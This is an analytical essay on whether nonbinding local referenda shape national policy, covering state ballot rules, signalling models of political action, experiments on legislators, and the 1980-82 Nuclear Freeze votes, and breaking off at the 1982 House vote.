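# Whether nonbinding local referenda shape national policy on contested technologies

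## What a nonbinding local vote is and how it could reach a national government

A nonbinding referendum, or advisory referendum, is a popular vote whose result no authority is legally required to carry out. The United States has never held a national referendum, so Americans vote on advisory questions in towns, cities, counties, legislative districts and states. Most of these questions concern local matters, such as the name of a school's sports teams. A few ask about something only a national government can settle, such as a war or the rules for a new technology.

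Vermont towns have held nonbinding votes on national issues for decades. Michigan Public's *In Vermont, small town meetings grapple with debate on big issues* (2026) mentions the push for a nuclear arms freeze in the 1980s, calls to ban genetically modified foods in 2003, and resolutions in March 2026 against war with Iran. Towns in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have voted on reactors and nuclear waste, and American localities are now voting on the data centres that run AI systems. The organisers have usually lost at the national level already, or expect to, and they hope a local majority will move national politicians who have so far ignored them. Sceptics answer that those politicians don't have to listen, and legally that is true. Whether they listen anyway is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

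### Referendum, local law, resolution, poll

News reports often run together four ways in which a place can express a view.

| Form | Who answers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory referendum | Every voter who turns out | None |
| Binding local measure | Every voter who turns out | Changes local law, for example by banning a type of building; binds no national government |
| Council resolution | Elected councillors only | None, when it addresses national policy |
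| Opinion poll | A sample that a pollster draws | None |

A binding question "becomes law", while an advisory one records public opinion, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Oak Park, Illinois Referenda Voter Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide for voters in a Chicago suburb. Even when a measure is binding, a state or national government can often pass a law that cancels local rules on the subject, which lawyers call pre-emption.

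Most of the confusion comes from the word "resolution." In Vermont, it means a text that residents adopt by popular vote at a town meeting. Elsewhere, it usually means a statement by a dozen or so councillors, which residents may or may not support.

An advisory referendum is more like a poll than a law, and its defenders say so. Illinois Policy, an advocacy group, argues in its explainer *What you need to know about advisory questions on Illinois ballots* that a referendum is better than a poll because the sample is often larger and consists of actual voters. That is true for measuring opinion in the town itself, but not in the whole country. Even if twenty thousand people vote in one suburb, a random national sample of a thousand people is a better guide to national opinion, with a margin of error of about three points.

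### Who can put a question on the ballot

At a New England town meeting, a town's voters debate and decide its business in person. In Vermont, the selectboard, the town's elected executive, draws up the agenda, called the warning. The Vermont Secretary of State's *Local Petitions* advises residents who want to add an item to ask the board first and to circulate a petition only if it refuses. Vermont law requires the warning to include any item requested by five per cent of the voters, provided they file the request at least 47 days before the meeting.

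This right to a vote covers only some subjects. The Vermont League of Cities and Towns (VLCT) advises local officials, and its *Model Town Meeting Articles* (2020) cites a 1969 court ruling that the subject must lie "within the province of the town to grant or refuse through its vote." Foreign wars fall outside that limit. The state's Supreme Court later applied the law to an advisory question about a local matter. After a school board in South Burlington retired the team name "Rebels", five per cent of the district's voters petitioned for a nonbinding vote on the change. The court held that they could not force one, and VLCT told its members that the same statutes govern cities, towns and villages. *How to properly petition*, a guide from the Town of Washington, Vermont, concludes that a selectboard may include advisory articles but need not include any that are unrelated to town business.

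Some towns have a stronger rule in their charters. Bennington's charter, in a section titled *Initiative; advisory votes*, lets voters petition for a nonbinding vote "to reflect public sentiment", again with signatures from five per cent of voters. Another Vermont charter extends the right to questions of "national, or international concerns" and lets officials reject a petition only if it has too few signatures. It requires signatures from ten per cent of voters for an article that would adopt a binding ordinance.

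In much of Vermont, a few local officials can decide whether a national question goes to a vote. Burlington's councillors voted in January 2026 to keep a resolution about Israel off the ballot. In Newfane, a town of about 1,650 people, residents urged the selectboard to block all future articles unrelated to town business. Their complaint was partly about wording. Michigan Public found no procedure in Vermont for vetting or editing a petitioned text, so a measure's supporters write the question themselves.

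Massachusetts handles that problem differently. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Questions of public policy submitted in certain districts upon application*, 1,200 voters in a state senate district, or 200 in a state representative's district, can request a ballot question instructing their legislator how to act. The attorney general decides whether it is a question of public policy. If it is, the attorney general and the state secretary write the ballot text themselves, in "simple, unequivocal and adequate form". A typical question in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' election records asked voters in the 31st Middlesex district whether their representative should "be instructed to vote in favor of" a constitutional right to health care.

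A vote to have a representative "instructed" is not legally binding, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Public policy questions; placement on ballots* requires officials to print "This question is not binding" on every such ballot. According to *Instructions to Representatives; Necessity of Majority Vote*, as published by Justia (2019), a result counts as an instruction under the state constitution only if yes wins a majority of all votes cast at the election, including blanks. In the health care vote, 12,588 people said yes, 6,966 said no and 2,917 left the question blank. Yes therefore won 64.4 per cent of the answers and 56 per cent of the ballots, enough to pass. If a quarter of voters had skipped the question, the same 64.4 per cent of answers would have been only 48 per cent of ballots, and the question would have failed as an instruction.

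These districts elect state legislators, who have no vote in Congress, so a question on a federal matter asks the state legislator to support, for example, a resolution addressed to the federal government. Cities and towns have a separate procedure under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Nonbinding public opinion advisory questions on local ballots*. A city council, a board of selectmen or an annual town meeting can place an advisory question on the municipal ballot. Residents can also propose one with ten signatures, and if the governing body refuses, they can force the vote with signatures from ten per cent of registered voters.

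Of the three states, Illinois gives petitioners the firmest right to a vote. If a petition has signatures equal to eight per cent of the votes the locality cast for governor in the last election for that office, election officials must put "any question of public policy" to the voters of the municipality, township, county or school district. A town that cast 10,000 votes for governor would need 800 signatures. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Petitions; filing*, "no legal effects shall result" whichever way the vote goes. Campaigners against data centres have used this law in 2026.

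Local boards can also place questions by resolution, and they get more time than petitioners. Macoupin County's *Initiating a Referendum* lists a deadline of 92 days before the election for petitions and 79 days for a board's resolution. According to the text at FindLaw, a locality may put no more than three public questions on one ballot, with some exceptions, and the first three validly filed go on the ballot. A council that dislikes a coming petition can therefore fill the ballot with harmless questions of its own if it files them early enough.

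Officials also turn to nonbinding votes after losing a policy dispute with other officials. In November 2026 Chicago will vote on whether to restart gunshot detection technology. The aldermen behind the question had tried and failed to stop the mayor from removing the system two years earlier. David Merriman, a professor of public policy, told CBS News that such a vote is "a kind of opinion poll" that also sends a signal to lawmakers and business (*Illinois ballots will include several advisory referenda during 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

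### Five routes to a national government

Nobody has to obey the result of a nonbinding local vote, so it can influence national policy only by other means. It could plausibly do so in five ways, each of which would leave different evidence. A campaign can use several at once.

A nonbinding local vote could affect national policy by informing legislators. A legislator who wants to be re-elected but does not know what her voters think can learn from the result and adjust her position. If this happens, legislators whose districts voted should shift more than those from similar districts that held no vote, and they should shift after the result. A stricter test is whether legislators whose districts voted no move away from the campaigners' position. If legislators all move toward that position regardless of how their districts voted, something other than information about voters' views is causing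 the shift.

A nonbinding vote can attract press attention. Katy Johnson-Aplin, a selectboard member in Newfane, defended resolutions on national issues on this ground, telling Michigan Public that a rally "doesn't work the same way" because only a formal vote gets the town's decision into the newspaper. Dan Dewalt, an activist in the same town, was behind calls in 2006 to impeach President George W. Bush, which got him onto network television and into *The New York Times*. He is surely right that the same words from a soapbox would have gone unreported.

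A local vote could influence politicians by drawing attention to an issue, even if they learned nothing from it about public opinion. Rasmusen (1993) analysed political messages with no content beyond "I want to change your mind very much", and argued that they can lead a politician to take an issue more seriously and investigate it. Evidence that votes had this effect should include national coverage that rises on the dates of votes and cites them as the reason for the story. It should also include a further step, such as a hearing or a rise in public concern, because coverage alone would not show that the attention had any effect.

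**A petition drive could recruit activists, even if the campaign loses the vote.** It gives volunteers a deadline and a reason to knock on doors, and it leaves organisers with a list of names. Dewalt said that isolated people gain hope and power when they hear of like-minded people elsewhere taking a stand. Evidence of recruitment would come from membership rolls, donations and new local chapters, especially if these grew faster in towns with petition drives than in comparable towns without them, and if the same people later took part in lobbying or election campaigns.

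**Candidates and parties may adopt a position** after seeing it win local votes, for example in forty towns. The evidence would be platforms and speeches that cite the votes, from politicians who had previously taken a different position or none. What these politicians do in office needs separate checking, because the written record of a real success looks much like that of co-optation, in which a government takes over a movement's language or a milder version of its demand in order to weaken the movement.

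A locality has **site control** when it can refuse the land, permit or official consent that a national programme needs. An advisory vote can make the mayor or council that holds this power more willing to refuse. Good evidence of this would be a cancelled project, an official with legal authority who refused because of the vote, and no sign that the developer was about to give up for commercial reasons. One cancelled project is not a change in national policy, which requires refusals to become so common, or suitable sites so scarce, that the government alters the programme. The government may also respond with pre-emption, which removes the locality's power to refuse. Site control gives a locality no influence over policies that need nothing from it, such as a treaty.

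### What a yes vote tells a legislator

The information route has the most developed theory. Political action takes time and effort, and one person's contribution hardly changes the outcome, so a self-interested person should leave it to others. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, showed that such a person may still have reason to act, because a rational leader takes a cue from the size of the movement. When many people make the effort, the leader infers that many are unhappy with the present policy. *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action* applies similar reasoning to an election between an incumbent who will keep the status quo and a challenger who will change it. In that model, voters take the cue and elect the challenger if enough people act beforehand.

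Votes that decide nothing fit this account fairly well. *Voting as Communicating*, a later model that builds on Lohmann's, treats support for minor parties as the same kind of signal. American minor parties won more than 20 million votes in 1992, mostly from people who can't have expected to elect a president.

How much a leader should learn depends on who acts and why. An example makes this concrete. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the public favours or opposes some measure. A town chosen at random will vote yes with probability 0.9 if the public favours the measure, and with probability 0.2 if the public opposes it. The town votes yes. By Bayes' rule, her new belief that the public is in favour is

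(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose campaigners picked the town because they expected to win there. A friendly town votes yes with probability 0.95 if the wider public is in favour, but also with probability 0.7 if the wider public is against. The same result now gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 0.58.

When campaigners hold votes where they expect to win, the results are subject to self-selection bias. A yes vote then carries much less weight, though the ballots, margin and headline may be identical to those of a vote without this bias.

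Campaigners can try to make up for the weak evidence from one friendly town by winning votes in several. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a town is to vote yes when the national public is in favour than when it is against. This ratio is 4.5 for the random town and about 1.36 for the friendly one. If the towns' results are independent, the ratios multiply, and it takes five friendly towns to match one random town. That assumption is generous, because towns that campaigners choose for the same reason, such as having a liberal college, will tend to vote alike whatever national opinion is, and a fifth yes then adds very little. A yes from a hostile town is much stronger evidence. If such a town would vote yes with probability 0.4 when the public is in favour and only 0.02 when it is against, a single yes there raises the legislator's belief that the public is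 in favour to 0.95.

The effect of a local vote also depends on what she already believes. If good national polls have convinced her that the chance of public support is 0.9, a yes from a friendly town might raise her estimate to 0.92, which won't change what she does. The information route should therefore work best on questions that pollsters have neglected.

In Lohmann's model, some extremists try to manipulate the leader by acting regardless of their private information, and a rational leader discounts for this. Some information never reaches the leader because it stays with extremists and with people who are rationally apathetic. For example, Newfane's resolution on Israel passed by 46 votes to 15 after hours of heated argument, and the quarrel had become so bitter that some residents skipped the meeting. Opponents pointed out that 46 people are less than three per cent of the town.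 A legislator who reads "Newfane supports" in the paper learns much more about the views of people willing to sit through a long meeting than about those of other residents.

In Lohmann's later paper, *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as actions. A careful legislator would therefore also count the towns where campaigners could have held a vote but chose not to, though few legislators probably have the time. A legislator who takes each yes vote at face value will overestimate support, which helps the campaigners until a poll measures it more accurately.

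A national vote would remove the selection of towns. The law professor Kevin Frazier has proposed that Congress put a set of nonbinding questions about AI to the whole country. In *Put AI on the ballot*, he notes that a Republican congressman sponsored a resolution for an annual nationwide poll of this kind as early as 1964. Campaigners turn to towns partly because Congress has never agreed to hold such a vote.

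### Experiments on legislators

The information route makes a claim that researchers can test directly, namely that legislators who learn what their constituents want will vote accordingly.

The best-known test is Butler and Nickerson's *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session on a set of spending proposals. The researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent district-by-district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Because the choice was random, the two halves should otherwise have faced the same pressures. The legislators who received their district's results voted with their constituents far more often than the other half did.

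The original estimate still stands, although a reanalysis of the data once put the total effect at about twice that size. Some legislators without the survey may have heard about it from colleagues, which would shrink the measured gap between the groups. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) tried to account for this and produced the higher estimate. Coppock then found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close to one another ideologically, and in a 2016 correction he withdrew the conclusion about spillovers for lack of statistical evidence.

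Two later experiments had very different results. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to view an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. The first experiment covered eight prominent issues, including abortion, gun background checks and the minimum wage. Some legislators could see figures for their district, while a placebo group could see only figures for their region. Despite repeated emails and a round of phone calls, 11 per cent opened the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3 per cent in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. In the first experiment, legislators' guesses missed district opinion by about 18 percentage points on average, with or without the district figures.

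That null result is tentative because fewer than 60 people, about a fifth of the 11 per cent who logged on in the first experiment, answered the follow-up survey, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The low take-up is harder to dismiss, since most legislators did not want the information enough to click on a link.

The two sets of findings can both be right. The researchers sent New Mexico's legislators the numbers shortly before a vote on a budget question that few people were following, whereas Kalla and Porter offered data on subjects where most politicians had taken sides long ago. Other work suggests that a lack of data is not the only reason for the resistance. In research that the Niskanen Center summarised, Alexander Furnas found that officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them, and Adam Thal found that correcting politicians'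 misperceptions about constituents' finances did not change their opinions.

These results are mixed for campaigners. Votes on new technologies may start out closer to the New Mexico case, since parties have often not yet taken a position, and become more like the other case as the issue becomes better known. Unlike either treatment, a local vote comes with newspaper coverage and organised people who will remember how the legislator responded, so it is harder to ignore than an email that may go unread. None of these experiments involved Congress or an actual referendum, so none of them is good evidence of a national effect.

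### Why causation is hard to show

If two hundred towns vote for a measure and the national government adopts it a year later, the votes may not have caused the decision. The public opinion behind the votes already existed, and it also influences politicians directly, through polls, letters, donations and fear of the next election. The government might have adopted the measure just as soon without the votes. For example, a reactor accident can turn a town against a nearby plant and the cabinet against nuclear power in the same week, without either influencing the other.

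Politicians can also influence voters. Broockman and Butler, in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them, and the letters moved those constituents towards the legislator's view. If towns vote for a cause after national politicians take it up, the votes may result from the politicians' change of mind. Campaigners also launch petitions when their cause is already gaining support, so votes will tend to come before policy changes even if they contribute nothing to them.

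Close votes offer one way to separate the effect of a referendum from the effect of the opinions behind it. A town that passes a measure with 50.5 per cent and a town that rejects it with 49.5 per cent hold nearly the same opinions, but only the first is reported as voting yes. If their legislators then behave differently, the vote itself is the likely reason. This method needs many close results and many legislators, and it measures effects on individual legislators' conduct. It can't be applied in the same way to a change in national policy, which is a single event with no comparison group.

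Most of the evidence that local votes influenced national policy therefore has to come from the order of events and from documents. The case is stronger if the government acted soon after the votes, before other pressures built up, and on the particular point the ballots raised. It is stronger still if officials' correspondence from the time shows that the votes worried them. Public tributes to the voters are weaker evidence, because a politician who changed position for another reason still gains by crediting the people.

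## The Nuclear Freeze votes in American towns and states, 1980–1982

The Nuclear Freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Between 1980 and 1982 its supporters put it to a vote in hundreds of New England towns, several dozen cities and counties elsewhere, and nine or ten states. Only the two governments could negotiate a freeze, so none of these votes could bring one about directly.

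### From a speech to a ballot question

In 1968 Randall Forsberg, an American living in Stockholm, took a temporary job as a typist at a peace research institute and decided to make arms control her career. By 1979 she was a doctoral student at MIT, and the American peace movement was small and divided. Some groups opposed a single new weapon while others wanted total disarmament, she recalled in *Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), recorded for the television series War and Peace in the Nuclear Age. In December 1979 she told a convention of about 600 activists to unite behind one demand that went further than stopping a single weapon but stopped short of disarmament. She argued that talk of nuclear war alone left people hopeless, so campaigners also had to offer a first step that people could work for.

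Forsberg also wanted the demand to apply to both superpowers. Several large peace groups were already calling for the United States to halt its own production. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them that if they made the halt bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." Her institute and three religious peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It ended with an appeal to local activists to seek endorsements from town councils, school boards, garden groups and Kiwanis clubs.

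The ballot question began separately, with Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher who worked at a community peace centre in western Massachusetts and had organised local referendums against nuclear power plants. In *Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1987), he traced the idea to autumn 1979, when the Senate was debating SALT II, a treaty that set ceilings on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon had proposed an amendment for a complete halt by both sides. Kehler could imagine asking his neighbours about a halt, but not discussing the treaty's numbers with them. He began organising a vote in January 1980, three months before Forsberg published the Call, and the two joined forces that spring. Wittner adds that the movement's national leaders were dismayed to find a question on the ballot so early.

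A mutual, verifiable halt suited a ballot because people could vote yes or no without knowing anything about missiles. "Mutual" addressed the objection that America would be disarming alone, and "verifiable" the objection that the Soviets would cheat. The proposal also required no action by the town. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982), Forsberg said the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. The same features made it easy to vote yes, since voters were endorsing a halt on two conditions that only negotiators could meet.

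### Massachusetts, November 1980

Kehler's question, which still used the word "moratorium", went before voters in three state senate districts that covered 62 cities and towns. Volunteers had collected signatures outside supermarkets, then spent the summer and autumn holding house meetings, showing films and giving presentations in schools. The question won by 59 per cent to 41 across the three districts, according to Time. Wittner reports that it won a majority in 59 of the 62 cities and towns.

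On the same day, Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a platform of military superiority over the Soviet Union. Kehler recalled that Reagan had also carried most of the towns that backed the moratorium. He told Time he concluded that a vote for Reagan did not necessarily mean support for the arms race.

How strongly the results support Kehler depends on how many people voted for both Reagan and the moratorium. In Colrain, where Kehler thought each had won by about two to one, at least a third of voters must have chosen both, assuming that everyone answered both questions (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). In a town that gave Reagan 50 per cent and the moratorium 59, the overlap could have been as small as 9 per cent. Even that is enough for Kehler's narrow point, because a vote for a president covers many issues and some Reagan voters plainly disagreed with him on this one. But Kehler also claimed more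 broadly at the time that the result proved the American public was ready to end the arms race, which three districts in one state could not prove.

Kehler stayed on the telephone until three in the morning after the election, but national editors were not interested, and only *The Nation* and some peace and religious journals carried the story. Activists elsewhere still heard about the vote and copied it. The historian Bradford Martin relates in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* that Nick Seidita, in California, remembered jumping from his chair at the news and deciding to put the freeze on his own state's ballot. In Vermont, David McCauley of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, used the Massachusetts campaign as his model. This is good evidence that one local vote led to others, because the organisers of the later votes named the earlier one as their reason.

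### Local votes before Washington

Forsberg and fellow activist George Sommaripa had drawn up a strategy for 1980 to 1984. It began with peace organisations, moved to major interest groups and a campaign to persuade "Middle America", and brought the issue into elections only at the end. The movement's first national conference, in March 1981, adopted a similar four-phase plan: show that the idea could win, build public support, put pressure on policymakers, and make the freeze national policy. Organisers put the headquarters in St. Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups that had offered to house it.

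Kehler, who became the campaign's first national coordinator, said it started locally because veterans of earlier movements expected to get "creamed in Washington" without a base of support around the country. Forsberg wanted the movement to "percolate up", with supporters approaching their own members of Congress once they were strong enough locally. By then, the local votes would also have given those members some evidence of their voters' views, though the evidence was weaker because organisers chose where to hold the votes.

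McCauley took the plan to Vermont's town meetings. One of his colleagues at AFSC writes that he promised 15 towns in 1981 and 175 in 1982, and that 17 Vermont towns voted for the freeze in 1981. Martin gives 16 for Vermont and New Hampshire together. By either count, only a small minority of towns took part that year.

By March 1982 the freeze was on town meeting agendas across Vermont. Wittner and Martin both report that 159 of 180 meetings approved it, while the AFSC account gives 177 approvals. The lower figure is probably safer, since two historians give it along with the number of meetings. Across New England, Time counted 257 town meetings by the spring, and the AFSC account puts the eventual total at 330.

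Towns voted on the freeze alongside ordinary business. In Cornwall, it came between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. Many opponents argued that a town meeting was the wrong place for the freeze, as Newfane's residents did decades later, rather than attacking the freeze itself. A retired army colonel thought it "pretty silly for us to be advising the country on foreign policy", though he admitted that the proposal was appealing. In Northfield, the freeze lost by one vote after an opponent called it presumptuous to instruct the president. Votes at these meetings were therefore partly about whether the town should vote at all, so the noes included some people who had no objection to a freeze.

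Between votes, organisers used the ballot question to find volunteers. Kehler said that residents opened up when canvassers told them they would soon have to vote on the issue. Supporters gathered more than 2.3 million petition signatures and delivered them to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. They also joined the rally against the arms race in Central Park on 12 June 1982, which drew between 750,000 and a million people. Forsberg estimated that the peace movement grew from a few hundred local groups to 5,000, each with ten or twenty members, which would be 50,000 to 100,000 people, though the St. Louis office could not keep an accurate list.

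Events other than the ballots also contributed to this growth. Reagan's officials were talking about surviving a nuclear war, and huge demonstrations in Europe in the autumn of 1981 made American front pages. Kehler repeated a joke that the campaign doubled in size whenever Reagan opened his mouth. Nobody seems to have compared recruitment in towns that voted with recruitment in similar towns that did not, so how much of the growth the votes caused is unknown.

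Organisers also persuaded elected bodies to pass resolutions. By spring 1982, Time had counted 31 city councils and six state legislatures that had passed them. According to Wittner, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils, and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had done so by November 1983.

In early 1982, Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to introduce a freeze resolution in Congress, earlier than Kehler and Forsberg had planned. They worried about getting ahead of their strategy but agreed because they could hardly turn down a senator of his standing. Kehler later credited the Vermont town meetings with finally attracting the national press, while Forsberg credited the Washington press conference announcing the resolution, where activists displayed a map of every major freeze centre. The events were too close together for the timing of the coverage to show who was right.

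### The autumn 1982 ballots

Statewide votes required different methods from town meetings. Officials told Seidita and his wife, Jo, that California law did not allow a national question on the state ballot, so a lawyer friend helped them rewrite the question as a law requiring the governor to write to the president. The measure, Proposition 12, was therefore binding on the governor but only advisory on nuclear policy. More than 700,000 Californians signed the petition, over twice the number required. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for media consultants and direct mail.

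The New Jersey ballot told voters that the secretary of state would send the result to the president and the leaders of Congress, according to the text in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. In Somerville, Massachusetts, residents voted on whether to instruct their state senator to support a resolution addressed to both superpowers, according to City of Somerville election records.

The political scientist Austin Ranney collected the results soon after the election. His article is among a White House aide's papers at the Reagan Library, in *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. The yes shares and the total below are calculated from his counts, which omit late absentee ballots and recounts. Turnout is given as a percentage of the voting-age population.

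| Place | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 641,514 | 205,018 | 75.8% | 24.4% |
| Massachusetts | 1,319,442 | 471,968 | 73.7% | 40.8% |
| District of Columbia | 79,219 | 34,366 | 69.7% | 23.3% |
| New Jersey | 1,255,468 | 643,780 | 66.1% | 34.3% |
| Oregon | 606,143 | 378,780 | 61.5% | 50.4% |
| Rhode Island | 161,852 | 112,011 | 59.1% | 37.7% |
| North Dakota | 139,089 | 98,882 | 58.4% | 50.3% |
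| Michigan | 1,585,809 | 1,216,172 | 56.6% | 42.7% |
| California | 3,795,732 | 3,439,082 | 52.5% | 39.6% |
| Arizona | 273,146 | 397,462 | 40.7% | 32.5% |
| **Total** | **9,857,414** | **6,997,521** | **58.5%** | |

Accounts differ on whether nine or ten states voted, mainly because Wisconsin voted in September and the others in November. Wittner counts all ten, while reports on the November election, such as *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "A strong vote for nuclear freeze", include only the nine that voted that month. Those nine include Montana, which is missing from the table because Ranney classified its question as a vote against basing the MX, a new long-range missile, in the state. If Montana counts as a freeze vote, the freeze won in nine of ten states. Otherwise, it won in eight of nine.

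The number of local votes is less certain. Two days after the election, Jagoda (1982) reported in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* that 29 cities and counties had approved the freeze. Wittner counts 37 localities that voted, all but three in favour, and Kehler remembered about 36 wins out of 39. The localities included large ones such as Dade County, Florida, which contains Miami.

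Nukewatch, an antinuclear group, gives a total of about 18 million local and statewide votes, of which 10.7 million, or 60 per cent, were in favour. Wittner calls this "the largest referendum on a single issue in U.S. history". Ranney's table shows that nine states and the District of Columbia supplied 16.9 million of the votes, or almost 94 per cent, so the cities and counties can have supplied only around a million. California alone supplied 43 per cent of the votes in the table, and excluding it raises the table's yes share to 63 per cent. Although the local votes added little to the total, they mattered to organisers as a model and a training ground.

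Campaigners had also hoped that the freeze would bring more people to the polls, but Ranney found no sign that it did. Turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for all the referendums he studied. Without Wisconsin's September vote and the District of Columbia's, the freeze average rises to 41 per cent, which is still ordinary.

### Defeats and organised opposition

Arizona was the only state to reject the freeze. Its Proposition 201 would have required the governor to write to federal leaders and made the last Sunday in May a "Peace Sunday" in memory of those killed in combat, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*. The commemorative day seems unlikely to have reduced the measure's support by nearly 20 points. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that Arizonans agreed with Reagan that a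 freeze would lock the country into inferiority, though the result alone can't show why they voted no.

Elsewhere in 1982, the campaign had little local opposition. Kehler called it "virtually none", and said reporters used to complain that they could not find a resident to argue the other side. Most opponents were Washington groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Security Council, with no organisation in small towns. He contrasted this with a later nonbinding vote on a nuclear plant in his area, when utilities outspent the plant's opponents ten to one. The utilities had a business to protect, but no company stood to lose a local plant if a town endorsed arms control.

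In California, administration officials toured the state to speak against Proposition 12. A small group called Californians for a Strong America also got a television advertisement with the actor Charlton Heston on the air by invoking the fairness doctrine, a federal rule that required broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy. The measure passed by only about five points, the narrowest win in Ranney's table. One state's result cannot establish that the opposition campaign narrowed the margin, but it suggests that lopsided victories elsewhere were partly due to the lack of such a campaign.

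Local opponents had begun to organise by New Hampshire's town meetings in 1983. A freeze campaigner told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that McCauley had shown a film about the arms race in a church in New London, where a few people in the audience objected that the Russians always cheated. McCauley remarked that they had a lot in common and should get together, and they did. Their New Hampshire Association for Freedom through Strength copied the freeze campaign's methods, bringing in its own speakers and films. The *Manchester Union Leader*, the state's large conservative newspaper, attacked the freeze every day before the meetings, so opponents could read their arguments aloud from it. The campaigner thought this was effective because few people at the meetings knew much about the subject. Most of the big votes of 1980 to 1982 had taken place before voters heard such arguments from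 their neighbours.

### The dispute over what a yes meant

Polls at the time showed even more support for the freeze than the ballots did. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 averaged 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, almost the same as six polls in 1982. Leaving out the undecided, that is 78 per cent in favour, about 20 points more than the freeze received in Ranney's table. Most of the states that voted were in the North and West, where the movement was strongest, so the selection of states should have raised the ballot result. The gap may partly reflect who turned out, and partly voters who liked the idea when a pollster described it but reconsidered after a campaign.

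Support also depended heavily on what people assumed about the Soviet Union. A week before the November election, Gallup's president, Andrew Kohut, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) that close to 70 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual, verifiable freeze, but that 61 per cent would oppose one that left the Soviets with a nuclear advantage, and 60 per cent did not trust them to keep a bargain. Martin cites a *New York Times*/CBS poll in which 72 per cent favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed if it preserved a Soviet lead.

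Both sides could cite these poll results. Reagan argued that the Soviets were ahead, which would make the majority on the second question the real verdict on the freeze. In her Call, Forsberg assumed that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that a freeze would keep them so. If she was right, the pollsters' condition described a freeze that nobody was proposing. The two sides disagreed about the military balance, and ballot questions limited to a "mutual, verifiable" halt left voters to make their own assumptions about it.

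Ohio's state senators had the same argument in May 1983, according to papers in the Reagan Library file. Supporters of a freeze resolution asserted parity in its text by quoting a Defense Department report that the two countries were "roughly equal" in strategic nuclear power. Senator Bill Ress proposed a substitute that dropped this passage and replaced the halt in testing, production and deployment with a mutual "reduction", which would have let some production continue. His substitute failed 17 to 16, and the freeze resolution passed 19 to 14.

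Campaigners also shaped the wording of their questions. In California, Willens insisted on adding language about verification and removed a clause that would have redirected weapons money to social needs, after polls suggested the clause could lose nearly 10 per cent of voters. New Jersey's question kept a version of it, with the savings going to "human needs and tax reduction", and still won 66 per cent. The offer of lower taxes may have helped, and the two electorates differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that Willens was wrong. Martin, in his Macmillan chapter, argues that making the text inoffensive won votes but weakened the moral case against militarism.

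A legislator reading the results could fairly conclude that most voters would welcome a freeze if the Soviets agreed to it and inspectors could check it. She would know much less about what voters wanted while no such agreement existed, for example when she voted on funding for a new missile. She also had little reason to think the issue would decide her re-election. Kohut said the economy was a far bigger issue than the freeze nationally, although the freeze might matter in particular districts. Even John Isaacs, who worked for a group trying to unseat the freeze's opponents in Congress, expected only 2 to 5 per cent of voters to choose a candidate because of it.

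## What the Freeze votes changed in Washington

In February 1982 Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a freeze resolution in the House of Representatives. Senators Kennedy and Hatfield presented theirs on 10 March. The historian Santese (2023), who used the papers of both the campaign and the White House, reports in *The SDI* that the text asked the superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a mutual, verifiable freeze and then to pursue reductions. Forsberg's Call had demanded an immediate halt, but the resolution left the date to negotiators. It was also nonbinding, like the town votes the campaign had already won.

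The town meetings of March 1982 came too late to have prompted Markey, and Hatfield had proposed a freeze in 1979, before anyone had voted on one. Earlier votes may have helped, since Kennedy and Markey both came from Massachusetts, where Kehler had won in 1980, but this evidence is only suggestive. The resolution more clearly helped the campaign. In November 1981, *The Washington Post* had reported that the American movement, unlike the European one, was not a mass phenomenon. Santese finds that national coverage began almost as soon as Kennedy and Hatfield presented the resolution.

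### Defeat in August, passage in May

A House committee approved the resolution in June 1982. On 5 August, after nine hours of debate, the full House rejected it by 204 votes to 202. The administration had lobbied hard to defeat the freeze or at least weaken it. Some members may also have voted no because the resolution combined the freeze with approval of SALT II, a treaty the Senate had never ratified. Voteview's database of congressional votes lists both measures in the resolution's title (*Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*).

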